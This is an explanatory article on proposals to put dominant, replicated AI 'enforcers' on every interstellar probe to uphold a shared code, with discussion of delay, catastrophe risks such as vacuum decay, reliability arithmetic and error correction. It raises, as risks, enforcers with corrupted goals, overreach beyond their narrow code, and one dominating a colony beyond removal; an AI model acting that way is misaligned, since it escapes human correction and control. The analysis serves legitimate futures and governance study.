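# Built-in AI enforcers for distant space colonies: can error-corrected copies keep far settlements under shared rules?

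## What is a built-in enforcer, and why would a distant colony have one?

A built-in enforcer is an AI system that would travel with an expedition to another star, stay in the colony that the expedition founds, and uphold a short list of rules there without waiting for orders from home. No such AI or colony exists yet. The idea belongs to a small literature on whether people living around many different stars could keep any law in common. The fullest account so far is *A nightwatchman on every probe* (August 2026) by Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of very advanced AI.

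In Forethought's plan, each colony's enforcer would be a replica, one of many copies of the same system that would all uphold the same rules, called the shared code. Each replica would also have to be dominant in its colony, with so large a lead in force and resources that nobody there could overpower it. The code would cover only a few matters, and the colonists would otherwise govern themselves as they liked. The plan has this odd combination of few laws and overwhelming power to enforce them because the stars are so far apart.

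### Distance and delay

No signal or ship can travel faster than light. A light-year is the distance light travels in a year, so a message to a colony ten light-years away takes at least ten years to arrive.

| From Earth to | Signal, one way | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes, as the planets move | 6 to 44 minutes |
| Proxima Centauri, the nearest star | 4.2 years | 8.5 years |
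| a star 50 light-years away | 50 years | 100 years |
| a point as far off as the Milky Way is wide | about 100,000 years | about 200,000 years |
| the Andromeda galaxy | about 2.5 million years | about 5 million years |

Suppose that in year 0 a faction in the colony 50 light-years away starts doing something every other settlement has forbidden, such as launching fast probes to seize stars that belong to others. Light from the launches reaches Earth in year 50. Even if astronomers notice at once and the government on Earth decides the same day, its order to stop arrives in year 100. If nobody in the colony is both willing and able to enforce the order, Earth has to send ships to do it. Ships that leave in year 50 arrive in year 106 at nine-tenths of the speed of light, or in year 550 at a tenth of it. By then the faction has had a century or more to build.

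Chasing the probes is worse. If they left in year 0 at nine-tenths of light speed, straight away from Earth, they are 95 light-years from Earth when the news arrives there. A pursuer that leaves Earth that day at 99 per cent of light speed catches them around the year 1106, more than a thousand light-years from home. If the probes fly towards Earth instead, observers there see the launch in year 50 and the probes arrive in year 56. At 99 per cent of light speed, the probes would arrive about six months after the light from their launch.

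A settlement five light-years from the offender could respond sooner than Earth. It would see the launches in year 5, and its response could arrive in year 10. But punishing an aggressor is difficult and takes a lot of resources, and Forethought expects that the nearest bystanders would stay out of the conflict and strengthen their own defences. Its example is a conquered galaxy, where news of the conquest might take millions of years to reach nearby galaxies. Forethought concludes that enforcement has to be local and has to prevent violations, since nobody can reliably punish them afterwards.

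Past empires give a rough measure of how much delay a government can bear. Kevin Kohler, whom Forethought cites in a footnote, has pointed out that empires held together with delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. Light travels a quarter of a light-year in three months. Every planet in the solar system is well within that distance (Neptune is about four light-hours away), but the nearest star is about seventeen times farther away. If the comparison is any guide, delay would allow Earth to govern Mars but not even the closest colony around another star.

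The three-month figure is only a rough guide. It is the longest delay that empires survived, but shorter delays aren't necessarily safe, since Britain lost thirteen American colonies that were much closer than Australia. Forethought also notes that nobody knows how quickly cohesion decays as the delay grows. And empires governed mainly through governors and garrisons with standing instructions and wide discretion, rather than by letter. That is already a kind of built-in enforcement, but governors had their own interests and garrisons could change sides. An AI enforcer is an attempt to fill the governor's role without those weaknesses.

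### Why not let the colonies go?

The simplest answer is to give up on common law and let every colony rule itself. Forethought calls the result "galactic anarchy". It quotes the investor Peter Thiel, who has praised outer space as a limitless frontier for escaping politics, as an example of the attitude it opposes. If space turned out to be defence-dominant, meaning that protecting a star system was much easier than attacking one, independent colonies would have little to fear from conquest. Forethought accepts this but still objects, because a single colony could harm the rest without conquering anyone. It could waste resources in a race to claim them, set off a disaster that spreads from star to star, or create suffering on an enormous scale behind defences that no outsider could breach.

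Trade is another, more ordinary reason to want an enforcer. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth strikes a bargain with Andy in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl will devote some of his resources to hedonium, a hypothetical form of matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, because Andy values it. In return, Andy will run computer simulations of Earl, because Earl would like there to be more of himself. Neither can easily check on the other, since hedonium and a computer simulating Earl probably look much the same from a distance. If Andy cheated and Earl did find out, it would be about two million years later, and Earl would have kept his side of the bargain the whole time.

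On Earth, people keep such bargains partly because cheating would lose them the next deal. That threat is weaker when the next deal is millions of years away and Andy's other partners would take even longer to hear about the cheating. An enforcer in Andromeda that both parties trusted could check what Andy's computers were running. An enforcer could also help provide public goods on a galactic scale, such as research or defence against aliens. Governments today fund public goods by taxing people who might otherwise leave others to pay.

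It is hard to say how much the trade argument supports built-in enforcers. It shows what colonists would gain by accepting one, but not that anyone should impose one on colonists who would rather do without the trade. To justify that, Forethought has to rely on its argument about the dangers.

### The proposal, clause by clause

The name "nightwatchman" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used "nightwatchman state" for a government that only protects people against force, theft and broken contracts. Forethought wants an enforcer with a similarly limited role at the scale of galaxies. It would be an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI system far more capable than any human.

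The first clause is that every probe leaving the solar system must carry an enforcer. This is stricter than necessary, according to a footnote, because a very slow probe, or one with no equipment for copying itself, is not a threat. The enforcer needs to be aboard the first probe that could win a race for space if it tried, or that could build something able to wreck other systems, but nobody knows how capable a probe has to be for that. A colony with a head start might outrun or overpower enforcers sent later, as in the chase above. The clause may therefore mean delaying the first launches until people have settled on a design and a set of rules, and perhaps until technology is close to its limits, when they would know which dangers the enforcer has to guard against.

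The enforcer would also stay dominant in the colony, keeping what Forethought calls a "decisive strategic advantage." To do so, it would probably have to monitor industry as it grows and, above all, watch for new superintelligences, making sure that each one either shares the enforcer's aims or cannot interfere with it.

The third clause lets the regime spread. No probe may leave a colony unless it carries a copy of the enforcer and its launch complies with any limits the code sets on racing for resources. If the first probes carry a copy, and no colony with a working copy can launch a probe without one, then by induction every colony has an enforcer, however many generations separate it from Earth. But if one colony's enforcer fails, that colony can send out probes without a copy, and every settlement descended from those probes is also outside the regime.

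That is why Forethought asks for such extreme reliability. It writes of "100% reliability" in the main text and explains in a footnote that the expected number of failures, over all civilisations and the whole future, should be far below one. If *N* is the number of settled star systems and *p* is the chance that the enforcer in any one of them ever fails, the expected number of failures is *N* × *p*, so *p* has to be far smaller than 1/*N*. If people settled every star in the Milky Way, which has at least 100 billion, *p* would have to be well under one in 100 billion. Forethought envisages billions of galaxies with millions of settled star systems each, which makes at least 10<sup>15</sup> systems, so *p* would have to be well under one in a million billion. Forethought admits that nobody can reach perfect reliability today. It hopes that backups, error correction (storing data with extra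 symbols so that a machine can detect and repair damage) and formally verified software will help. Formally verified software comes with a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, but not that the specification is a good one.

The enforcer would also prevent anyone in the colony from doing what the code prohibits. To do so, it or a delegate it trusts would have to be able to audit how people use computers and other resources. Forethought thinks the enforcer might need to monitor every large industrial facility in the system. It hopes this will be enough, without surveillance of each individual like the "freedom tags" described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. How strict the monitoring is could depend on the stakes. Missing a few people who evade a galactic tax would not be a disaster, but monitoring for something that could destroy the universe would have to be nearly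 perfect.

Two further clauses are optional. People in different systems who make a voluntary agreement could name the enforcers as its guarantors, which would settle the trouble between Earl and Andy. Forethought also says that "maybe" the enforcer would collect taxes and spend them on public goods. Taxing for moral purposes would go beyond the minimal role of a nightwatchman state, and somebody would have to decide which purposes to fund.

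Under the last main clause, enforcers would accept updates from legitimate authorities, for instance when "everyone votes" to add a prohibition, or when somebody discovers a new way to destroy the universe and every enforcer needs to watch for it. Forethought doubts that enforcers would often need the second kind of update, because science will probably have identified such dangers before settlement starts. It doesn't specify who votes or how. It notes that the expansion of the universe will eventually carry some settlements beyond the reach of any message from the centre, leaving them under the last version of the code they received. The enforcers could also switch themselves off once people have settled every reachable system and the galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another, but then nothing would prevent a colony from creating extreme suffering within its own borders.

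Forethought presents this as close to the least control that would avert catastrophe. The alternatives it considers are a wise AI that makes every important decision in each system, or a future that gives up on diversity and fills space with one thing. It also acknowledges the plan's risks, including locking in a bad code and having the same bug in every enforcer at once.

### Where the idea came from

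Forethought doesn't claim the idea is original, and mentions that people around the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in 2024, had been thinking along these lines for a while. The most thorough groundwork is in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They concluded that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would with high probability make it possible to build institutions that keep the same purpose for millions and plausibly trillions of years, provided that most of the world's economic and military powers joined to set up the institution and gave it the means to defend itself. The purposes they list include "Enforce a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction".

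Finnveden and colleagues had already described much of the enforcer, including stored goals protected by digital error correction and surveillance that suppresses rivals. Their dominant institution would watch others closely enough to stop them from building superweapons, building a competitor, or leaving its domain to colonise empty space. Forethought's version instead lets people leave and sends a piece of the institution with them. This requires rather more than Finnveden and colleagues described, because they reasoned about one institution that already has uncontested dominance. An enforcer would have to establish its dominance afresh in every new colony, starting from whatever fits on a probe.

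The idea of a built-in enforcer also comes from proposals for keeping the peace on Earth. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an essay by an AI alignment researcher, describes a superintelligence with the narrow job of stopping invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the building of rival superintelligences. The United States and China might agree on it to avoid an all-out AI race. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the system would announce that the invasion would fail. If that didn't deter Russia, it would destroy the weapons without hurting anyone. The researcher later learned that Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, and the AI researcher David Dalrymple had considered much the same idea in 2022 under nearly the same name.

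That essay treats space as something to keep closed for now. In its example, England signs a treaty in 1700 giving the other great powers all of Canada in exchange for the whole Milky Way outside the Earth. Nobody today would honour that treaty, because the signatories neither spoke for later generations nor understood what they were trading away. The essay therefore argues that the night watchman should block early claims of that kind. The night watchman is also meant to be temporary and open to correction. A consensus of the major powers could amend its duties or retire it, and a court or panel could settle what its rules mean in doubtful cases. This is easy to picture when all the parties are within a second's signal of one another, but a copy fifty light-years away would have to settle a doubtful case alone or wait a century for a ruling.

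Forethought credits Avi Parrack, who has worked there as a researcher, among others, with extending the idea from Earth to other star systems. In a comment on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Parrack suggested that a mature science of intelligence could produce an enforcement system that is very capable yet verifiably restrained. The system might use provably safe intelligent agents, narrow automatic protocols, or both. Narrow protocols deserve more attention than they have had, because a protocol that only checks outgoing probes is much easier to verify than a superintelligence with the general task of preventing disasters.

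Forethought's proposal for built-in enforcers was prompted by a single sentence in a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a long scenario that Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in July 2026. In the scenario, which they mean as a recommendation and not a forecast, the world's governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The supplement covers the governance of space. As Forethought quotes it, one way to protect property rights might be to make every colonising probe "carry a nightwatchman ASI" that keeps the colony from seizing what belongs to others. Seven weeks later Forethought had developed this into a plan and extended the enforcer's job from guarding property to preventing catastrophe and extreme suffering. It also argued that the supplement's markets and votes for choosing rules depend on something of this kind, because rules have no effect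 if nobody can enforce them across the universe.

A critic on the forum LessWrong objects in *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* that the scenario turns the distribution of wealth from before advanced AI into permanent rights over the cosmos. The critic says this would let some people buy up other people's galaxies and create a lasting underclass, though a rich one by 2026 standards. The objection also bears on enforcers, because an enforcer that upholds property preserves whatever division of property it starts with for as long as it lasts.

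### What would have to be true

The proposal works only if several separate conditions all hold, ten of which are listed here. If each had a 90% chance of holding and they were independent, all ten would hold about one time in three. They are surely not independent, because mastering how to build trustworthy AI would improve the odds of several at once. The figure is therefore an illustration, and probably a pessimistic one. The failures would also differ in severity. A colony that breaks away without an enforcer would return to galactic anarchy and its dangers, while one whose enforcer has gone wrong would be ruled by something that nobody there can remove.

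1. Somebody can insist on an enforcer before the first capable probe leaves, and can hold everyone to it, including rivals in a hurry.
2. The builders know how to give an AI system the goals they intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call this an unsolved problem and suspect that enough time and effort would solve it.
3. The enforcer's program and the shared code survive copying and storage without damage, over millions of years and many generations of colonies.
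4. An undamaged copy also keeps the same aims while it learns about a world its makers never saw.
5. The replicas can recognise one of their number that has failed or fallen into the wrong hands, and can agree on what to do about it, although their messages take years.
6. The enforcer remains the strongest power in its colony as the colony grows, invents things and builds AI systems of its own.
7. Forbidden acts leave traces that the enforcer can see in time. If a small hidden laboratory could set off a catastrophe, watching the factories would not be enough.
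8. The code is right to begin with, or authorised people can correct it across interstellar distances without giving impostors the same opening.
9. No single flaw disables or corrupts all the enforcers together.
10. The enforcer sticks to its list, and people can verify that it will before they hand it the power. For Forethought this is the crux: without strong guarantees that an enforcer would uphold the narrow code and nothing else, it would probably oppose its own proposal.

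## Could one distant colony endanger all the others?

Putting an enforcer that nobody can overpower in every colony is a drastic step, and the case for it depends on how much harm a single colony could do without one. Forethought lists a wasteful race for resources, suffering on an enormous scale that outsiders could not stop, and a galactic catastrophe, meaning a disaster that starts in one star system and could spread and destroy the others. Other writers add war between colonies. How much each harm matters depends partly on how well a star system can defend itself.

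### Ten ways to end a galactic civilisation

In 2025 Jordan Stone, a researcher at Imperial College London, argued in detail that one colony could ruin all the others. Settling other worlds protects humanity from asteroids and nuclear war, since neither is likely to destroy every settlement at once. Stone looked for disasters that would still threaten a civilisation spread across a galaxy, and listed ten. For each, Stone guessed the chance that it is possible and the chance that it would end a galactic civilisation if somebody set it off. Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, disputed several entries.

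The self-replicating machines are spacecraft that build copies of themselves from materials they find. Dangerous ones would carry weapons and hunt for inhabited systems. Strange matter is a hypothetical, very stable form of matter that might convert ordinary matter on contact. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

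| Threat | Possible? (Stone) | Would it end a galactic civilisation? (Stone) | Finnveden's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% | Doubtful: an advanced civilisation could spot and destroy them |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% | No firm view |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% | 50% is the chance that decay is possible in principle, not that anyone could trigger it |
| Decay of subatomic particles | 10% | 100% | No firm view |
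| Time travel | 10% | 50% | 50% seems high |
| Changes to fundamental physics | 10% | 100% | No firm view |
| Interactions with other universes | 10% | 100% | No firm view |
| Societal collapse or loss of value | 10% | 100% | Worrying, but too broad, and need not spread from one place to everywhere |
| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% | Defence probably wins |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% | Defence probably wins |

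No threat scores 100% in both columns, but Stone thinks it extremely likely that at least one is both real and fatal. Multiplying the two guesses in each row, then combining the results as if the rows were independent, gives a chance above 99%. But the guesses are rough. The low figures for speculative physics mostly reflect ignorance, and Stone wrote that a conservative number would be more like 1%. Stone also suspects that the list covers fewer than half of the real dangers, because a scientist today is about as well placed to name them all as an ancient Roman was to foresee the risks of AI.

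One colony is enough to start such a disaster, so every new colony adds another chance of it. Stone therefore wants a ban on interstellar travel until people have worked out a system of government that meets six requirements:

1. It spreads ahead of human settlement, or at least along with it, throughout the reachable universe.
2. Nobody can overthrow, manipulate, sidestep or avoid it.
3. It knows every possible route to a galactic catastrophe or to astronomical suffering.
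4. It can observe any activity that belongs to one of those routes.
5. It has the power to stop anyone from completing one.
6. It can recognise emerging alien civilisations and either join with them or work with them, so that the other requirements continue to hold.

Stone remarks that perfect knowledge, perfect observation and the power to intervene come close to a description of God, and may require a superintelligence. Forethought's enforcer is meant to meet most of these requirements by travelling on every probe, staying dominant and auditing industry. The hardest requirement to be sure of is knowing every way a colony could endanger the others, because nobody can check that a list of dangers is complete.

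### The arithmetic of many colonies

Suppose people settle 10 billion star systems, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of ever setting off a galactic catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes is 10<sup>10</sup> × 10<sup>−9</sup> = 10. If the colonies are independent of one another, the chance that not one of them does it is

(1 − 10<sup>−9</sup>)<sup>10,000,000,000</sup> ≈ *e*<sup>−10</sup> ≈ 0.000045,

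or about 0.005%. Any single colony could reasonably ignore a one-in-a-billion risk, and yet the galaxy as a whole would almost certainly suffer the disaster.

In answer to Stone, the philosopher Toby Ord used a small model to weigh this effect against the safety of spare planets. Each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every planet, and survivors can resettle the planets that fail. With one planet, the risk of losing everything is about 10% per century. With two it falls to about 1%, and with six it is close to its minimum, at roughly seven in a million. After that, each extra planet adds more danger than safety, and with a million planets the risk is about 63% per century. Ord chose the numbers arbitrarily, but for a wide range of them the risk falls and then rises as planets are added.

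Stone's conclusion that a catastrophe is effectively certain needs two corrections. First, some of the uncertainty is about physics, which is the same for every colony. If there is a 25% chance that vacuum decay can be triggered at all, it can add at most 25% to the total risk, however many colonies there are. Second, the conclusion requires that the risk not fall too quickly over time. If the risk is 1% in the first century and halves every century after that, the total never exceeds 2%.

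The same arithmetic shows how reliable an enforcer would have to be. Let *N* be the number of colonies, *q* the chance that a colony without an enforcer would start a catastrophe, and *f* the share of such cases that an enforcer would fail to stop. The expected number of catastrophes is then *N* × *q* × *f*. Keeping it to 0.01, which means roughly a 1% chance of even one, among 10 billion colonies requires the following:

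| Chance that an ungoverned colony starts a catastrophe | Expected catastrophes with no enforcers | Most cases an enforcer may miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 100 million | 1 in 10 billion |

Forethought's requirement that almost no enforcer ever fail is therefore right for a galaxy full of reckless colonies, but stricter than necessary for one where almost nobody would attempt anything so dangerous. A failure early in the settlement of the galaxy would be worse than a late one, because more colonies would descend from the one that lost its enforcer. An enforcer might also cause a catastrophe itself, since it would have the power and the knowledge to do so. If the chance of that is *e* per colony, it adds *N* × *e* to the expected number of catastrophes, however well the colonists behave. To stay within the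 same 0.01, *e* has to be below one in a trillion, even though an enforcer may be allowed to miss one plot in a thousand.

People could also reduce the number of colonies able to do harm. Ord suggests that most settlements might contain no people, people living contentedly with simple technology, or people in virtual worlds who cannot affect anything outside. Stone has since considered a cap on how many star systems any one group may own, set below the number needed to cause a catastrophe, but someone would still have to enforce it.

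### Attack and defence between the stars

The worry about war goes back to a 2018 paper by the philosopher Émile Torres. Torres expected settlers to split into many species with different minds, religions and politics, too far apart for any common government to police. They would live in what Thomas Hobbes called a state of "warre", in permanent fear of one another even when nobody was fighting. Torres concluded in Nautilus that colonising the universe could raise rather than lower the probability of human annihilation.

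Ćirković (2019), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, replied that war over such distances makes little sense. An attacker would have to send an expedition across light-years to fight defenders who are better informed and better supplied, and who could destroy whatever the attacker hoped to steal. The attacker could nearly always take undefended stars instead. Ćirković allowed an exception when one side has far better technology, but thought this unlikely between two human factions. He also argued that natural selection produced aggression, and that minds that no longer reproduce biologically would lose it.

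The reply's military argument is stronger than its psychological one. A colony doesn't need inherited aggression to become dangerous. If colonies vary in how eagerly they expand, the more eager ones will end up with more stars and more descendants, whatever kind of minds they have.

Finnveden's argument for defence is that distant targets are hard to hit. To destroy something very far away, an attacker has to concentrate a great deal of energy on a very small spot, and a target that moves unpredictably will not be there when the energy arrives. Someone near the Sun who fires a laser at a habitat near Proxima Centauri, 4.2 light-years away, has to aim using light that is 4.2 years old, and the beam takes another 4.2 years to get there. If the habitat changes its speed by one metre per second, a slow walking pace, during those 8.4 years, it will be up to 270,000 kilometres from where the attacker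 expected it. Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher on the far future, made a similar point in the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, saying that a missile takes months to reach Mars, which gives people there time to move out of the way.

A planet can't dodge, and a guided missile can correct its course, so the argument is stronger for scattered habitats than for worlds like Earth. Finnveden himself says only that the chance that attackers have the advantage is below 50%. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) says people often assure him that defence wins in space, and he finds their confidence surprising. Stone at first expected attackers to win, because a self-replicating probe could study any defence and redesign itself to beat it. In a follow-up, Stone concluded that physics favours defence, though by how much is still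 unknown.

Ćirković also dismissed Torres's idea of weapons that could destroy a whole galaxy. Pulling the stars of the Milky Way apart would take tens or hundreds of millions of years and about 6 × 10<sup>50</sup> joules, as much energy as converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns would release. But that estimate is for a weapon that has to supply all the energy itself. A disaster that gets its energy from what it destroys, as a forest fire does, would only need to be started.

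### Could anybody trigger vacuum decay?

Vacuum decay is the purest example, and no defence would help against it. Physicists call the present state of empty space a false vacuum if a state of lower energy exists. A bubble of the lower-energy state, once it formed, would gain energy in proportion to its volume but would have to pay for its surface. For a bubble of radius *R* the total is

*E*(*R*) = 4π*R*<sup>2</sup>σ − (4/3)π*R*<sup>3</sup>ε,

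where σ is the energy cost per unit of surface and ε the energy gained per unit of volume. Bubbles smaller than *R* = 2σ/ε shrink and vanish. Larger ones grow, and their walls soon approach the speed of light, so that hardly any warning could run ahead of them. Gas bubbles in a fizzy drink form in the same way.

Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, surveyed 105 physicists and received 20 answers. On average the respondents gave a 45.6% chance that our vacuum is false, but their answers fell into three groups. Seven answered between 70% and 95%, mostly because the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, predicts a false vacuum. Seven answered 10% or less, mostly because they doubt that the theory holds at such high energies. Six chose 50%, often as a way of declining to guess.

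The respondents then estimated the chance that, if the vacuum is false, arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger its decay. The reported average is 18.8%, but eleven of the twenty said zero and five said 90% or more. Those five answers alone would bring the average to at least 22.5%, so the published figures are slightly inconsistent. Four of those who said zero argued that if decay could be triggered, the hot early universe or some natural event since would already have done it. Those who answered near 100% argued that a determined civilisation can eventually do anything the laws of physics allow. Stone, Saleh and colleagues suspect that some respondents guessed low, perhaps unconsciously, for fear of newspaper stories about dangerous particle colliders.

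Stone and Finnveden had the same argument about what physics allows. Finnveden's counterexample is a black hole of 10<sup>100</sup> kilograms. Physicists can calculate how it would behave, but nobody could make one, because the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>53</sup> kilograms of matter.

Binder (2026), in *Destroying the universe*, goes through the possible methods one by one. Damon Binder puts the chance that we live in a false vacuum at about 90% and the chance that an advanced civilisation could deliberately trigger its decay at about 25%. The 25% combines two possibilities:

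- The instability may lie in the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass. Binder gives this a 70% chance of being real. If it is, there is a 10% chance that somebody could build the right bubble directly, and a 6% chance of doing it by way of tiny black holes. Together these come to about 10%.
- The instability may come from quantum gravity, the unfinished theory of gravity at the smallest scales. Binder gives an 80% chance that such an instability exists and a 20% chance that somebody could exploit it, which makes 16%.

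Making the Higgs bubble would take less than a kilojoule of energy, roughly enough to warm a cup of water by one degree. The difficulty is precision, because a great many Higgs particles would have to converge as a single spherical wave, and Binder knows of no way to prepare even one of them in the right state. Colliding particles hard enough to make tiny black holes seems to require engineering on the scale of a galaxy.

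Binder's calculations weaken the argument that, if particle collisions could destroy the universe, natural ones would already have done so. Pairs of cosmic rays have collided at energies close to those where the Higgs field becomes unstable, so just building a bigger accelerator is probably safe. But a civilisation might aim a large number of particles at one point in a carefully prepared pattern, which has never happened naturally.

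The losses depend on how fast people spread. In Binder's simplest model, colonists expand at the speed of light and have some chance of triggering decay as soon as they arrive in each galaxy. Settlers at the edge survive because a bubble that starts behind them never catches up. If *n* triggers are expected within reach and *n* is large, about 12/*n* of settled galaxies survive, or roughly 1% when *n* is 1,000. If colonists travel more slowly and somebody triggers decay early enough, the bubbles overtake the frontier too and almost nothing survives. Binder concludes that a complete free-for-all in space would be unwise.

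Three changes lower the chance that something on the list is both real and fatal from above 99% to about 28%. Binder's 25% replaces Stone's 50% for vacuum decay, Stone's own conservative 1% replaces the other physics guesses, and the threats that Finnveden thinks defenders could withstand or that would not spread are removed. Nearly all of the remaining 28% comes from vacuum decay. The figure falls within Stone's more recent range of 20% to 70% for all such threats together. That is still a very large chance of losing almost everything, and it probably justifies some common control over the relevant experiments. Monitoring would be easy if triggering vacuum decay took an accelerator as long as a galaxy is wide, but very hard if a kilojoule and a clever arrangement were enough.

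### The race to the empty stars

A colony can also hurt the others without attacking anybody, by racing them for unclaimed stars. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson worked out where such a race could lead. He assumed that colonists have varied values and are free to act on them, and that nobody can enforce property rights in empty star systems, so each system goes to whoever lands first.

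In Hanson's model, a probe lands and founds a colony, which grows and then launches *N* new probes. Some of these break down or hit dust on the way. If a colony has to launch *A* probes for one to arrive, it founds *N*/*A* new colonies on average. If *N*/*A* is greater than 1 for a group at the front of the wave, that group can pull ahead of the others by launching a little earlier or sending its probes a little farther. Groups keep doing this until *N*/*A* falls to 1. At the frontier, all growth then goes into replacing lost probes, and the only colonists who remain there are those who sacrifice everything else for speed. Hanson compares them to a wildfire that consumes the easy fuel and moves on. Those left behind, if they keep their ancestors' values, use what remains to try to catch up.

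Strong defences would probably make the race worse. If nobody can dislodge the first arrivals, landing first is worth even more.

Carl Shulman, who also worked on *AGI and Lock-in*, replied to Hanson in 2012. He imagined two civilisations, one that wants to fill the stars with happy lives and one, the Locusts, that wants only to expand. The first can race just as hard as the Locusts and turn to making happy lives once there is nothing left to claim. Its probes need only an extra instruction about what to do afterwards, a tiny amount of data beside everything else they must carry. Shulman guesses that this might slow travel by one part in a trillion, which would put the first civilisation a hundredth of a light-year behind after the Locusts had covered 10 billion light-years. The expansion of the universe also limits how many galaxies anyone can reach, so the Locusts would run out of galaxies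 to claim long before such a small advantage could add up.

Hanson agreed that this could work for a civilisation that controls a large part of the early frontier and has enough foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that it is easier to program patience into a probe than to find it in a human being. His reply depends on probes keeping their instructions unchanged over immense distances, which built-in enforcers would also have to do. It also doesn't eliminate the waste, because the happier civilisation would still burn resources for as long as that gained it more stars.

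Hanson's selection effect also needs many generations of colonies. Sandberg's *Space races* points out that if probes make very long jumps, there are few generations and selection has less time to work, although competition within a civilisation could still change its strategy. In Hanson's *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

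Carlsmith separates two problems. In an ordinary race, everyone wastes resources and would prefer not to, so all the racers have a reason to sign an agreement and to want it enforced. An enforcer that checks each launch against a speed or fuel limit would be a good way to hold them to it. But some colonists might value growth and consumption for their own sake. They would burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster and consider that a success, so no treaty would appeal to them. The only remedies Carlsmith sees are to stop anyone from creating such beings or to stop them from becoming powerful. These remedies frighten him because the people who impose them may intend something mild and end up with stagnation or tyranny. He is also unsure how bad a universe of pure expanders would be, since beings clever enough to build starships might still be conscious and curious. Even so, he thinks the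 best futures would need a good deal of this kind of restraint.

How much enforcement the race justifies depends on what the colonists want. If Shulman is right that most of them have other goals, the race would cause limited waste, and a treaty with inspections at launch might be enough. An enforcer with overwhelming force is justified only if some colonists want to burn everything, and nobody knows whether any would.

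### Suffering behind safe borders

Torres imagined planets rebuilt as computers that simulate billions of suffering minds. Ćirković objected that this ignores the good simulations, and that wild animals will go on suffering on Earth whether or not anybody leaves. These are fair objections to giving up on space, but not to a rule against torture, which would still allow the good simulations.

Strong defences would also make this harm worse, because neighbours who discovered such a place could not stop it by force. Avi Parrack, one of the people Forethought credits with developing the idea of enforcers, argues that people need common government to survive if attackers have the advantage, and to stop cruel colonies if defenders have it. In his view, they could do without it only if good values tended to win by themselves.

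Suffering in one colony could also endanger the rest. Stone thinks the most likely reason anyone would deliberately set off a galactic catastrophe is to end suffering they can't stop any other way. Someone who believed that a distant system was full of tortured minds, and who knew how to trigger vacuum decay, might see doing so as a mercy.

Ćirković's deepest objection to Torres also applies to built-in enforcers. He argues that the worst crimes in history came from attempts to impose uniformity, not from diversity, and he suspects that any single authority over all of civilisation might be just as repugnant. An enforcer in every colony is such an authority, even if it has few rules. Its defenders have to show that the harms it would prevent are bad enough to justify it, and that no milder remedy would prevent them.

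If defence is dominant, the threat of conquest gives colonies almost no reason to accept a built-in enforcer. The race for resources is a reason to limit launches, but not obviously a reason for permanent supervision. Vacuum decay is a reason to accept an enforcer if somebody could trigger it, and so is extreme suffering. Colonists would find it much easier to agree about vacuum decay, because almost everyone, whatever they value, wants the universe to go on existing, and physicists may be able to settle whether the danger is real before the first probe leaves. To forbid extreme suffering, people would first have to agree on which beings can suffer and how much is too much, and then trust an enforcer to apply that judgement for millions of years to kinds of minds that do not exist yet.

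## Can a rulebook or a mind be copied exactly for millions of years?

The shared code has to survive millions of years in storage and a new copying every time a probe leaves a colony. Someone who copies a drawing by hand gets every line slightly wrong, and the next copyist can't tell which errors were in the original, so the errors build up. Computers avoid this because they store data as bits, which are either 0 or 1. If a memory cell storing a 1 has lost a tenth of its charge, the computer still reads a 1 and can restore the full charge.

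A rulebook of a hundred thousand words takes up about five million bits, while an AI system with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how it behaves, takes up 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits at 16 bits each. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that storing a whole mind is worth the extra space. Writing preserved the Bible, but nobody can ask its authors about a dilemma that new technology has created. An AI system could spend a long time discussing difficult cases with the people whose rules it will uphold, and colonists could later start up a fresh copy and ask it. Almost all AI systems run on discrete numbers, so their builders can store them exactly. Storing a human mind this way would first require a complete digital simulation of a brain, which nobody can make yet.

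### Votes, parity checks and repair

The simplest protection is to store every bit three times and use the majority value. If each copy has a 1% chance of flipping, the majority is wrong only when at least two of the three flip, which happens about 0.03% of the time. With five copies, the majority is wrong about 0.001% of the time.

Parity checks do a similar job with less storage. A parity bit records whether a group of bits contains an odd or an even number of 1s. If one bit flips, the parity no longer matches, so the machine knows that something is wrong but not where. In 1950 Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published a way to find the error by using overlapping groups. His best-known code protects four data bits with three parity bits:

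| Check | Positions in its group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

To store 1011, the machine puts the four bits in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. It then fills positions 1, 2 and 4 so that every group has an even number of 1s, which gives 0110011. Suppose position 6 flips, leaving 0110001. Check 1 still passes, but checks 2 and 4 fail. Since 2 + 4 = 6, the machine flips position 6 back.

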